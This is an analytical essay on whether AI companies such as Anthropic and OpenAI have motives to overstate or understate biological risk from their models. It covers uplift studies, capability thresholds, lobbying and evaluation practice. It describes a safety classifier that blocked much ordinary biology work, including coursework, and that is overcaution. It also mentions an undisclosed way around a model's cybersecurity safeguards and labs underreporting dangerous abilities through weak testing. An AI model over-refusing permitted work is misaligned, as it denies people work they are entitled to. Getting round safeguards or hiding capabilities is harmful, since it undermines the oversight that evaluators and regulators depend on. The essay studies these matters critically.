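# Incentives to Inflate or Play Down Biological Risk: AI Companies and Intelligence Agencies Compared

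## What claims are being compared, and why do the speaker's motives matter?

Biorisk is the risk that a biological agent, such as a virus or a bacterium, causes large-scale harm. Much of the recent debate concerns whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, help people make or improve biological weapons. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that build the models. The leading companies test new models before release and publish the results in documents called system cards, but they withhold a good deal, including many of the test questions, the records of what users typed and the details of their defences.

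Intelligence agencies have been in a similar position for much longer. Since the Cold War they have told governments, and sometimes the public, that foreign states were secretly developing biological weapons, citing defectors, intercepted messages and satellite images that few outsiders could examine. Some of these claims proved correct, such as the one about the Soviet programme, but others proved wrong, as the one about Iraq did after the 2003 invasion. Audiences face much the same problem with companies and agencies, because both have private evidence, meaning evidence the audience cannot examine, and both stand to gain or lose by what the audience believes.

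### What each speaker claims

AI companies make different kinds of claims about biorisk, which rest on different evidence. A capability claim is about what a model can do, such as whether it can help a novice with laboratory work. Companies support these claims with test results, and outsiders with access to the model can run their own tests.

A misuse claim is about what particular people did with a model. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The evidence for a claim like this is normally in the company's own account records. The quoted phrase does not establish what the scientists intended, since work that could support a weapon could often support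 a vaccine too.

A safeguard claim is a claim that a company's protections prevent the dangerous use or theft of a model. Whole products depend on such claims. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic explained that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. It offers Fable to everyone because Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations that want Mythos for biomedical or security work must apply through a verification programme.

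A statement about overall risk usually combines claims about capability and safeguards. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic said its best model at the time had high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge, but rated the risk from known types of weapon as "very low but not negligible". That rating is low in large part because of the safeguards, so a reader who doubts the safeguard claim has reason to worry more about the model's capability than the rating suggests.

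An intelligence agency first has to establish that a biological programme exists, which nobody needs to do for a commercial AI model. It then has to say what the programme can do (which biological agents, in what quantity, with what means of delivery) and what it is for. Purpose is the hardest to establish, because a state needs much the same equipment and organisms to make a vaccine as to make a weapon. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention therefore permits work with dangerous agents for protective and other peaceful purposes, so an accusation of cheating is largely an accusation about intent.

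The two sets of claims are most alike on capability, although the agency describes people and buildings and the company describes software. The agency's claims about purpose resemble the company's claims about misuse, because both concern what somebody meant to do. The company's claims about safeguards have no real counterpart, because they concern its own product, whereas the agency does not control the foreign programme it describes.

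### Uplift and the thresholds built on it

Companies usually describe capability in terms of uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. Measured uplift therefore depends on what the model is compared with. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the early experiments. In 2023 one team gave small groups of students without scientific training access to chatbots, and concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. The team had no comparison group using the internet alone. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, had 45 participants plan an attack, some with the internet and a model and others with only the internet. The plans made with a model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran a trial with 100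 people and also found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3, but Peppin and colleagues noted that it did not fully report its methods or the statistical significance.

Those models are long obsolete and the results no longer bear on what current ones can do, but the design problem remains. A plan is also far from a weapon, because someone still has to obtain materials, grow the agent, test it and disperse it, and a study of planning doesn't measure any of those steps.

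Both companies have since written uplift into capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger protections. The current documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Each sets a lower threshold for known weapons and a higher one for new weapons. Anthropic's system cards call its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, for "chemical and biological".

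| Threshold | Whom the model helps | To do what | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons (CB-1) | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Maintains "ASL-3" protections: automatic filters on conversations, vetting of exempt users, rewards for people who find ways round the filters, security against theft |
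| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | A well-funded team that would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists | Design and deploy a new weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse | Extends protections at least as strong to more uses, and sends policymakers recommendations on early detection |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Requires strong safeguards before release |
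| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody, if the model can run the whole process without human help | Develop a highly dangerous new agent (or, with no human involved, make a regulated one) | Halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

The thresholds are less exact than the table suggests. Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people and OpenAI asks whether it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance", but neither company puts a number on "significantly" or "meaningful". They also use different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, before the public had ChatGPT, while Anthropic's comparison for novel weapons is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A model can therefore be well above a threshold and still add little to what a rival's model already offers. Anthropic's February report treats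 two questions separately: how much risk its systems add to the risk from other developers, and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. A company can truthfully say both that its model gives dangerous help and that it adds little to the danger, so it is worth checking the baseline before suspecting a motive.

Thresholds also change. In February 2026 Anthropic described its novel-weapons threat as moderately resourced groups causing damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In May Anthropic (2026) announced that it had revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", and the July text refers to a well-resourced team and harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. An assurance that a model fell below the threshold therefore means something somewhat different in September than it did in February.

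### Finding a danger and failing to rule it out

A company may apply stronger protections because it has evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, or because it has been unable to show that the model has not. The second case, called precautionary activation, accounts for the best-known examples from 2025. In its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that it could not rule out uplift at the level that called for ASL-3 protections, and it released the model with them in place. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to GPT-5 while writing that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described this as the pattern at multiple companies in 2025. These companies did not report finding that their models could help novices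 build weapons.

Anthropic's wording has since become more definite. In June 2026 it wrote that it would "treat" its Claude Mythos 5 model as having CB-1 capabilities, which describes how the company will act. In September it wrote that, in its judgment, Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities", which is a belief about the model itself. The change may only be a matter of drafting, but a careful reader would give the later wording more weight as a statement about the model.

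OpenAI went through both stages in public over a different danger, cyberattacks. It first announced that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a model then being tested. By the time it published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

The evidence for Astra was more mixed on biology. OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory know-how and set the bar for each at roughly the level of a strong human expert. Astra scored 56% on 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, above the bar of 31%. It also scored 48% on errors hidden in unpublished laboratory protocols, above the bar of 36%, but its 41% on errors in well-known published protocols was below the bar of 54%. The fourth test covered tacit knowledge that people learn only at the bench, and Astra scored 63% against a bar of 80%. But it had refused many of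 those questions because OpenAI had trained it to refuse some dangerous requests. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90%.

OpenAI therefore counted three of the four tests as passed, though it said two of those three might have become too easy to be informative. It concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" and added that studies with people in real laboratories might change that conclusion. In the summary of the same chapter, however, OpenAI wrote without qualification that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology. Anyone who quotes only the summary will present a precautionary classification as a finding.

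Reassuring findings vary in strength in the same way. OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical in biology because it scored below the threshold on four tests of biological design and prediction. OpenAI also acknowledged that such thresholds are hard to set, and that test results are a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting or further training might draw out more. The results therefore support the claim that OpenAI looked for Critical capability and did not find it, but not the stronger claim that Astra lacks it. Anthropic gave a similar warning about Mythos 5 in June. It judged the model to be below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards the model could give well-resourced attackers significant uplift.

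### Inflating and playing down

Inflating a danger means presenting it as greater or more certain than the speaker's own evidence supports. Playing it down means presenting it as smaller or less certain than that evidence supports, and includes not looking for evidence. Both definitions compare a statement with the evidence the speaker had, not with what turns out to be true. A company that tests carefully, reports a danger and turns out to be wrong has made an honest error. An agency that misses a programme because it had no source inside it has not played down the danger. A company that writes that it cannot rule a danger out, and is adding protections for that reason, is not inflating the danger, because it has told its audience how weak the evidence is.

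OpenAI published two figures for Astra's tacit-knowledge score, 63% and 90%, and explained the difference, so it neither inflated the danger nor played it down. It would have been playing the danger down if it had published only the 63%, compared it with the bar of 80% and concluded that the model lacked the skill, because it knew that refusals had lowered the score. Publishing only the 90% as the model's true result would have inflated the danger.

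A failure to look for risk is harder to judge. Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's full abilities, and weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought this had little effect on its conclusions. Because Anthropic reported the gap itself, this looks like an ordinary shortcoming. But a company that deliberately omitted the same techniques and didn't disclose it would have published similar scores.

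These definitions are hard to apply because they refer to the speaker's own evidence, which the audience often cannot see. Governments sometimes open an agency's files years later, and a company's internal messages may come out in a lawsuit, but people have to decide what to believe well before then. They can at least ask what the speaker stands to gain.

### What a motive does to the weight of a claim

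Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much a speaker's motive should matter. Suppose that, before hearing from the company, a reader puts the chance that its new model is dangerous at 20%, and that the company warns the public about 90% of dangerous models. How much a warning should raise the reader's estimate then depends on how often the company also warns about safe models.

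Say that it does so 30% of the time. Out of 100 models, 20 are dangerous and the company warns about 18 of them. The other 80 are safe, and it warns about 24 of those. So 18 of its 42 warnings are correct:

P(dangerous | warning) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%

If the company warns about only 5% of safe models, false alarms fall from 24 to 4. The probability of danger after a warning is then 18 in 22, or about 82%, even though the warning could have the same wording in both cases.

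The same arithmetic applies to an all-clear. Suppose the company gives one to 95% of safe models, or 76 of the 80. If it also gives one to 40% of dangerous models, that adds 8, and a model with an all-clear still has an 8 in 84 chance of being dangerous, or about 9.5%. If the company clears only 5% of dangerous models, the chance is 1 in 77, or about 1.3%.

A speaker's motives can affect these error rates. A speaker who profits from alarm will probably raise false alarms more often, and one who profits from calm will probably clear dangerous models more often. A motive to inflate risk mainly makes warnings less reliable. The company that warned about 30% of safe models stayed silent about 58 models, and only 2 of those were dangerous, a little over 3%. If a reader suspects a company of exaggerating risk, that suspicion gives little reason to distrust its silence.

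A high rate of false alarms doesn't prove bad faith either. An honest company that activates protections whenever it cannot rule out a danger will activate them for many safe models. The reader's only mistake would be to treat each activation as a finding of danger.

A speaker's motive does not by itself show that a claim is false. Even a warning from the company with the loose standard raised the probability of danger from 20% to 43%. Its warnings would carry no information only if it were as likely to warn about a safe model as a dangerous one. They would be evidence of safety only if it were more likely to warn about safe models, and a wish to cause alarm would not produce that pattern. Someone who gains from sounding an alarm also gains when the danger is real. Washington had political reasons to think the worst of both Moscow and Baghdad, and it was right about the Soviet programme and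 wrong about the Iraqi one.

The 30% and 5% figures are made up, and the real ones can't be worked out from the speaker's motives. Finding them requires the speaker's record on earlier claims or someone else's test of the same model.

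## What could an AI company gain by overstating biological danger?

People who accuse AI companies of exaggerating biorisk usually mean Anthropic, since it has warned about it for longer and in more detail than most of its competitors. They say its warnings lead to rules that hurt other developers, make its models sound impressive, attract investors and create demand for restricted versions. A motive alone does not make a warning false, so the test is whether the company acts as it would if it had the alleged motive, especially where a sincere believer would act differently.

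### Rules that hurt competitors

The most common charge is that an established company talks up danger to get a regulatory moat, meaning rules it supports because they burden competitors more. In the best-known version, reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that was damaging startups. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). (The DMV issues American driving licences, and Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive.) Both times, Sacks inferred the strategy from Anthropic's public warnings and lobbying. As a venture capitalist, he has his own interest in how the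 government treats startups.

Fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose testing and reporting cost every developer $20 million a year, a figure invented for illustration. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year by August 2026, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Kahn, so it would pay 0.03% of its revenue. A startup with revenue of $100 million would pay 20%. A licensing system would also add delay, which is harder on a company with one product and a few months' cash.

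A company that sells access to its models would probably gain the most from limits on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Open-weight models are cheap substitutes for paid ones, and biological risk is an unusually good argument against them because a developer cannot filter the conversations of people who run the model on their own computers. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a Senate subcommittee that bad actors might repurpose open-source models once powerful ones existed. In August 2026, as Kahn reported, he said he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. The argument about filtering is correct, but it also helps Anthropic, which sells access to its own models.

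*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that large AI firms can gain when regulators define danger by computing power. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI singled out models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, partly because of the danger of biological and other weapons. Gupta and Reddie object that computing power is a poor guide to that danger, since a small specialised system can be dangerous and a large general one harmless. They add that large firms can afford reports, secure facilities and outside evaluators, which smaller labs often cannot. They also argue that such rules give the few firms that own the computers more say over what evidence exists and which risks count.

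All of this would be true even if everyone who wrote the rule was sincere, so it is not evidence of intent. The threshold also spares most small labs, because few of them could afford a training run that large. In Gupta and Reddie's account, commercial pressure mostly loosened the controls. In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended its compute-based export rules. Within four months it announced it would rescind the extension, citing the burden on industry. The government later approved sales of advanced chips to selected customers in China in return for a share of the revenue.

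### What the companies lobbied for

Since 2024, established AI companies have had a mixed record on supporting strict rules, and the richest have mostly resisted them. If the main purpose of the warnings were to keep out competitors, these companies should have been asking for such rules.

| Measure | Who would bear the burden | Anthropic | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Asked for weaker enforcement, then said the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, supported it |
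| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws (2025, rejected) | No developer, since it would have removed burdens | Opposed it | OpenAI and Google had asked the White House for federal rules that would override state ones |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025, voluntary) | Developers of the most capable models | Signed | OpenAI and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security |
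| California's SB 53 (2025, now law) | Mainly developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Endorsed it | OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European agreements instead |
| Mandatory screening of DNA orders (2026, before Congress) | Sellers of synthetic DNA and makers of synthesis machines | Its chief executive signed a letter in support | Leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta signed too |

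SB 1047 was the strictest of the American bills on AI models, and it explicitly covered biological weapons. Anthropic asked legislators to drop the bill's proposed state agency, which would have had power over every large developer, and to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. A company that wanted regulation to protect it from competitors should have welcomed the agency. Anthropic's requests look like those of an ordinary company trying to limit the cost of regulation. They are also hard to reconcile with its most alarming statements, which weakens the case that its conduct comes only from belief in the danger.

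SB 53 suits Anthropic better. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, and Anthropic urged California to pass it. Amodei (2025) said in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. If the hypothetical $20 million cost applied only to companies that weren't exempt, the startup would pay nothing, and a company just over the threshold would bear the heaviest burden, 4% of its revenue.

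Amodei also argued that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups, because tens of thousands of them are its customers. That answers only part of the charge, since the startups that buy Claude are mostly not the ones that train competing models. The exemption is a stronger point in his favour, because it protects both kinds of startup. But Anthropic had published a safety policy since 2023, so the new duty required little extra work from it, while a large competitor that had published less would have more to do. The record best fits a version of the moat theory in which a company supports rules that it already follows and its large rivals do not, but a company that sincerely thought such rules were needed would do the same.

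The exemption also came later. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei suggested that Congress could go beyond voluntary commitments by "mandating these tests for all models", and he did not mention small firms. He said that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this might be necessary. By August 2026, according to Kahn, he was saying that Anthropic tried "very hard" to design proposals that would slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. The public record doesn't show whether he changed his position in response to criticism, as Sacks might argue, or had worked out the details, as Amodei might say.

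### The June 2026 letter to Congress

The letter on DNA screening is the clearest case of AI executives using biorisk to ask for a law. Its text appears in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a conservative-leaning think tank that helped to organise the letter. Laboratories order synthetic DNA online, and since the early 2000s scientists have known how to rebuild some viruses from it. The signatories wanted Congress to require DNA sellers and the makers of synthesis machines to check requests for dangerous sequences and verify that customers were legitimate. Sellers would also keep records so that investigators could trace any threat that screening missed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, reported that Senators Tom Cotton,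 a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced a screening bill in February.

AI developers would bear almost none of the cost, so signing is weak evidence of how seriously their executives take the danger. The law also wouldn't protect them from competitors, because a startup that trains models would be no worse off than Anthropic. They might benefit indirectly if Congress felt less need to restrict AI models because someone else was checking DNA orders. This is a guess about motive, though, and many of the biologists and security officials who signed had no such interest.

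The charge of self-interest better fits the DNA companies that signed, such as Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies. Many of the largest sellers already screen orders voluntarily, and a mandate would impose the same cost on competitors that don't. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists industry support as one source of the policy's momentum and regulatory capture as one of its risks. The mandate may still be good policy.

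The signatories presented the danger as uncertain. They called the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and wrote of "a real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers to biological weapons. They also said that the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI, which may be why Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, signed. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article had a much stronger headline, according to which the executives had warned that AI was "making it too easy to design and create bioweapons".

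### Prestige and sales

Weapons and vaccines draw on much the same biology, so a company that warns its model is dangerous comes close to claiming that the model is good at biology. The warning can therefore also serve as advertising. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, Anthropic claimed a big lead in drug discovery when it launched Claude Fable 5, and immediately faced a backlash because it was sending users' biology and chemistry questions to an earlier model.

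Critics had called the warnings marketing before that. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public and gave access to about 40 selected companies. Small (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable 'Weapons We Can't Even Envision'*, reported objections from Sacks and from Perry Metzger, chair of the policy group Alliance for the Future. Metzger said the hype had "spread like wildfire". Anthropic's own warning, as Small described it, was about cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals. The headline's phrase about weapons came from Roman Yampolskiy, a researcher outside the company, who had also mentioned biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic could therefore gain a reputation for having a biologically dangerous model from someone else's remark.

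The prestige is probably real, but it gives a company little reason to exaggerate biological danger in particular. A company that only wanted to impress people could publish its drug-discovery results without mentioning weapons. It would also have little reason to write, as OpenAI did of GPT-6 Astra, that it was treating the model as dangerous only as a precaution.

An anonymous biologist makes a different complaint in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post published by Cremieux. The writer accuses Anthropic of making strong public claims about biological risk on poor public evidence, because outsiders can't see what is in its virology and DNA-screening tests and so can't judge them. The writer therefore looked at BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark that Anthropic released, and found what appeared to be careless errors. One question asked which human organ a dataset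 came from, although the genes were from a mouse. Another named a bacterium as the contaminant in a sample whose DNA matched a fungus.

The writer had examined the benchmark only briefly, had used an AI model to check some of the answers, and conceded that some of the criticisms might be mistaken. BioMysteryBench also tests the analysis of biological data rather than knowledge of weapons. Still, it seems reasonable to trust private tests less when the public ones contain mistakes. The post does not show a motive, though, since careless testing can be perfectly honest. (The post's sponsor, Mechanize, builds training environments for AI developers, so it may have an interest in light regulation too.)

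A company might also warn about a model in order to sell privileged access to it. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* gave the price as $10 per million input tokens (the fragments of words that models process) and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of the earlier Opus 4.8. But Fable was the version that blocked biology, so customers were not paying extra for dangerous biological knowledge. If Anthropic had issued the warnings to sell looser safeguards to verified life scientists, it would probably have had its verification programme ready for them when it launched Fable in June, but in August it was still promising biologists a route to Fable-level capabilities. This motive is more plausible in cybersecurity, where a developer can sell the same model to the people who must fix the flaws it finds.

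### Investors

Investors might pay more for a company whose product sounds powerful enough to be dangerous. Anthropic's valuation rose during the years it was issuing warnings, reaching $965 billion in a May 2026 funding round, but its revenue rose too. Amodei put annualized revenue at $7 billion in October 2025, and Kahn reported $47 billion for May 2026 and $65 billion for August, partly because of demand for coding tools. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Sales growth on that scale could explain the valuation without any contribution from warnings about biological risk.

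The evidence that danger claims raised the valuation is therefore only correlational. The Next Web described the launch of Fable 5, which came shortly after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares, as "carefully calibrated for maximum commercial impact". That may well be true of the timing, but a company preparing to sell shares would want a good launch whether or not the product was dangerous. Testing for an effect would require separating the warnings from the news of better models that usually comes with them, for instance by comparing how the share price moves after biorisk announcements and after ordinary launches. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares until November 2026, so there is very little price data to compare.

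Anthropic's statements to investors are easier to examine. Of the 335 pages in the prospectus it published in October, 93 cover risk factors, including the use of AI to build deadly weapons (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The section is nearly 70,000 words long, compared with about 15,600 for Meta's equivalent (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The prospectus includes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

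Securities law gives any company a reason to list whatever might go wrong, so the length of the list in Anthropic's S-1 reveals little about what its executives think likely, even if it looks like boasting of its dangers to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the document closely and thought nearly the opposite, that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound as much as possible like a normal company. If he is right, the company softened its warnings for investors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it issues them to raise money. It was also not short of money, since by his reckoning it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

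A commentary in The State of AI argues that for five years, talking about existential risk had almost no downside for Anthropic and set it apart from other developers. It argues that a prospectus is different because the company is legally liable for what it writes there. The commentary is persuasive about the change in liability, but less so about the earlier warnings having had little downside, at least for biology in 2026.

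### What the warnings cost

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5. A classifier, a smaller AI system, checked each request and sent anything biological to the less capable Opus 5. It often diverted questions from people who wanted to understand a symptom or a laboratory result, and the anonymous biologist complained that it stopped undergraduate coursework too. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its own testing. Fable still would not handle virology, toxicology or molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use it for their work.

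An earlier release partly offset this loss. Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the general release by weeks or months, so using the crude one let it start selling Fable to programmers and everyone else sooner. But a company that privately thought the danger trivial could have released the model without the delay or the block. Anthropic's loss of an entire professional market for at least two months is therefore better evidence that it believed in the danger than any statement.

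The government's action against Fable was more expensive, but it had little to do with biology. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June the company was ordered to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. Officials had learned of a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, a flaw Anthropic considered minor. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) relays reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the method and took it to the White House. Anthropic restored general access at the end of June after promising to let federal authorities test new models before release, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

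The anonymous biologist thought Anthropic had partly brought this on itself, because Amodei had just published an essay that compared AI to nuclear weapons and called for the government to have the power to block releases. Such statements may well have made officials more willing to act, though nobody has shown that they did. Bove attributes the Pentagon's earlier decision to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" to a different cause, the company's refusal to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

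Harm that the company did not foresee is also poor evidence of what it believed when it gave the warning. Its later behaviour is better evidence. By mid-June one analyst, David Linthicum, was telling Roytburg that fights with the government hurt Anthropic more than anyone else and would hurt its future valuation. On the day of the order, Anthropic still repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent legal process. Eight weeks later it wrote that Fable could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". With a share sale months away, a company that was warning only for effect would by then have had good reason to stop.

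### Do the executives believe it?

The simplest alternative explanation is that Anthropic's leaders think the danger is real. Some of the company's staff evidently think AI is dangerous. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported that one Anthropic researcher, Coxon, had resigned with a warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague had put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. The State of AI reported that Coxon had described Anthropic's safety work as sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. Coxon was leaving and so had little reason to flatter the company. But these fears were about AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence of what the company believes about biology.

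Belief and self-interest can also be hard to separate inside a company. People who worry about AI are more likely to join a company known for that worry, and once there, their colleagues, and often their shares in the company, make it easier to keep worrying. Such a company could overestimate the danger for years without anyone lying.

Internal messages would be the best way to tell the explanations apart. Without them, a useful check is whether the company publishes reassuring findings, which someone who wanted only to alarm people would tend to withhold. Anthropic has published several, including its judgment that Mythos 5 fell below its threshold for new weapons. Another check is whether a company describes the danger the same way to different audiences. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus counts against Anthropic on this point, although it could mean that the company played down the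 danger to investors rather than exaggerating it to everyone else.

### The 2023 forecast

Amodei's Senate testimony of 25 July 2023 offers another check, because it included a forecast with a date. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts on the steps in bioweapon production that can't be learned from Google or a textbook. He said the models of the time could supply some of those steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw "a substantial risk" that AI systems would "be able to fill in all the missing pieces" unless developers put guardrails in place, giving far more people the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack. The forecast was for July 2025 to July 2026.

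Specialists disagreed from the start about how much AI models add to the danger of biological weapons. For *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, Matsakis (2023) interviewed Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a George Mason University scholar who had talked to former American and Soviet weapons scientists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that each stage of making a weapon needs its own trained experts and that a chatbot cannot replace what people learn by hand in a laboratory. Rocco Casagrande, whose firm Anthropic had hired to test Claude, told Matsakis that the models were much better at science than he had expected and that the results concerned him.

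Amodei's forecast is hard to score, partly because he predicted a "substantial risk" without giving a probability. Even if he had said 30%, the forecast could have been sound and the event still not have happened. He was also describing models without guardrails. The leading companies added guardrails, so the absence of a known AI-assisted attack doesn't count against him.

He was broadly right about what AI systems would know. In June 2026 the signatories of the DNA letter, many of them life scientists, wrote that AI systems outperformed PhD-level virologists on questions about difficult laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. Anthropic decided the same month to treat Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, but if the company cited that decision as evidence that he was right, it would be judging its own forecast.

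The evidence on practical work is less favourable to him. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether 153 novices completed a core set of laboratory tasks. That supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's position at the two-year mark, but the trial did not test the much more capable models that existed when the third year ended.

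Amodei was right about the direction and roughly right about the pace, but his full claim, that models would supply everything an attacker lacked, had probably not come true by mid-2025 and remained unproven a year later. That is a respectable record, and somewhat better than one would expect from someone who only wanted to frighten senators. It is harder to judge whether he went beyond his evidence in 2023, because he described the study to the subcommittee only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing. He said the officials and research institutes Anthropic had already briefed all found the results "disquieting", but the public had no way to check this.

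## What could an AI company gain by playing the danger down?

A company that finds its new model dangerous has to respond, and almost every response takes time or money. A reassuring finding lets it release the model sooner, spend less on protections and annoy fewer customers. These motives are more ordinary than the ones critics attribute to Anthropic, and they apply to every developer, including those that have never warned about biological risk. Ho and Berg (2025) wrote in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, that one reason readers might trust outside testers more than the companies is that a lab can gain by underreporting dangerous abilities or by not testing for them properly.

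### Rivals, safeguards and customers

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. At that pace, a company that stops for two months to build new protections can fall a model behind. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) described in-house teams and outside evaluators working under intense time pressure to meet commercial schedules. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), pointed out that a rule requiring tests before release also gives a company a reason to rush them.

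The safety policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also made each company's protections depend partly on what other developers did, according to clauses quoted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025). Under its policy, OpenAI could lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without any, but it would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

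Anthropic's policy originally committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, noted that some of the old unilateral promises had become recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic did retain its commitment to maintain at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds regardless of its competitors. Its argument for the change may well be right, but a company that simply wanted to keep up with its competitors could make the same argument.

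Safeguards also cost money when nobody is attacking. Besides filtering conversations, a company has to protect the model's weights, the file of trained parameters, because a thief could run the model without any filters. Anthropic recorded in its log of policy changes that it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to. The old wording excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers the standard was meant to stop. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and every insider working for a foreign state. Anthropic called the revision minor, while Stein-Perlman presumed that the company could not meet the old wording. The timing fits his explanation but doesn't prove it.

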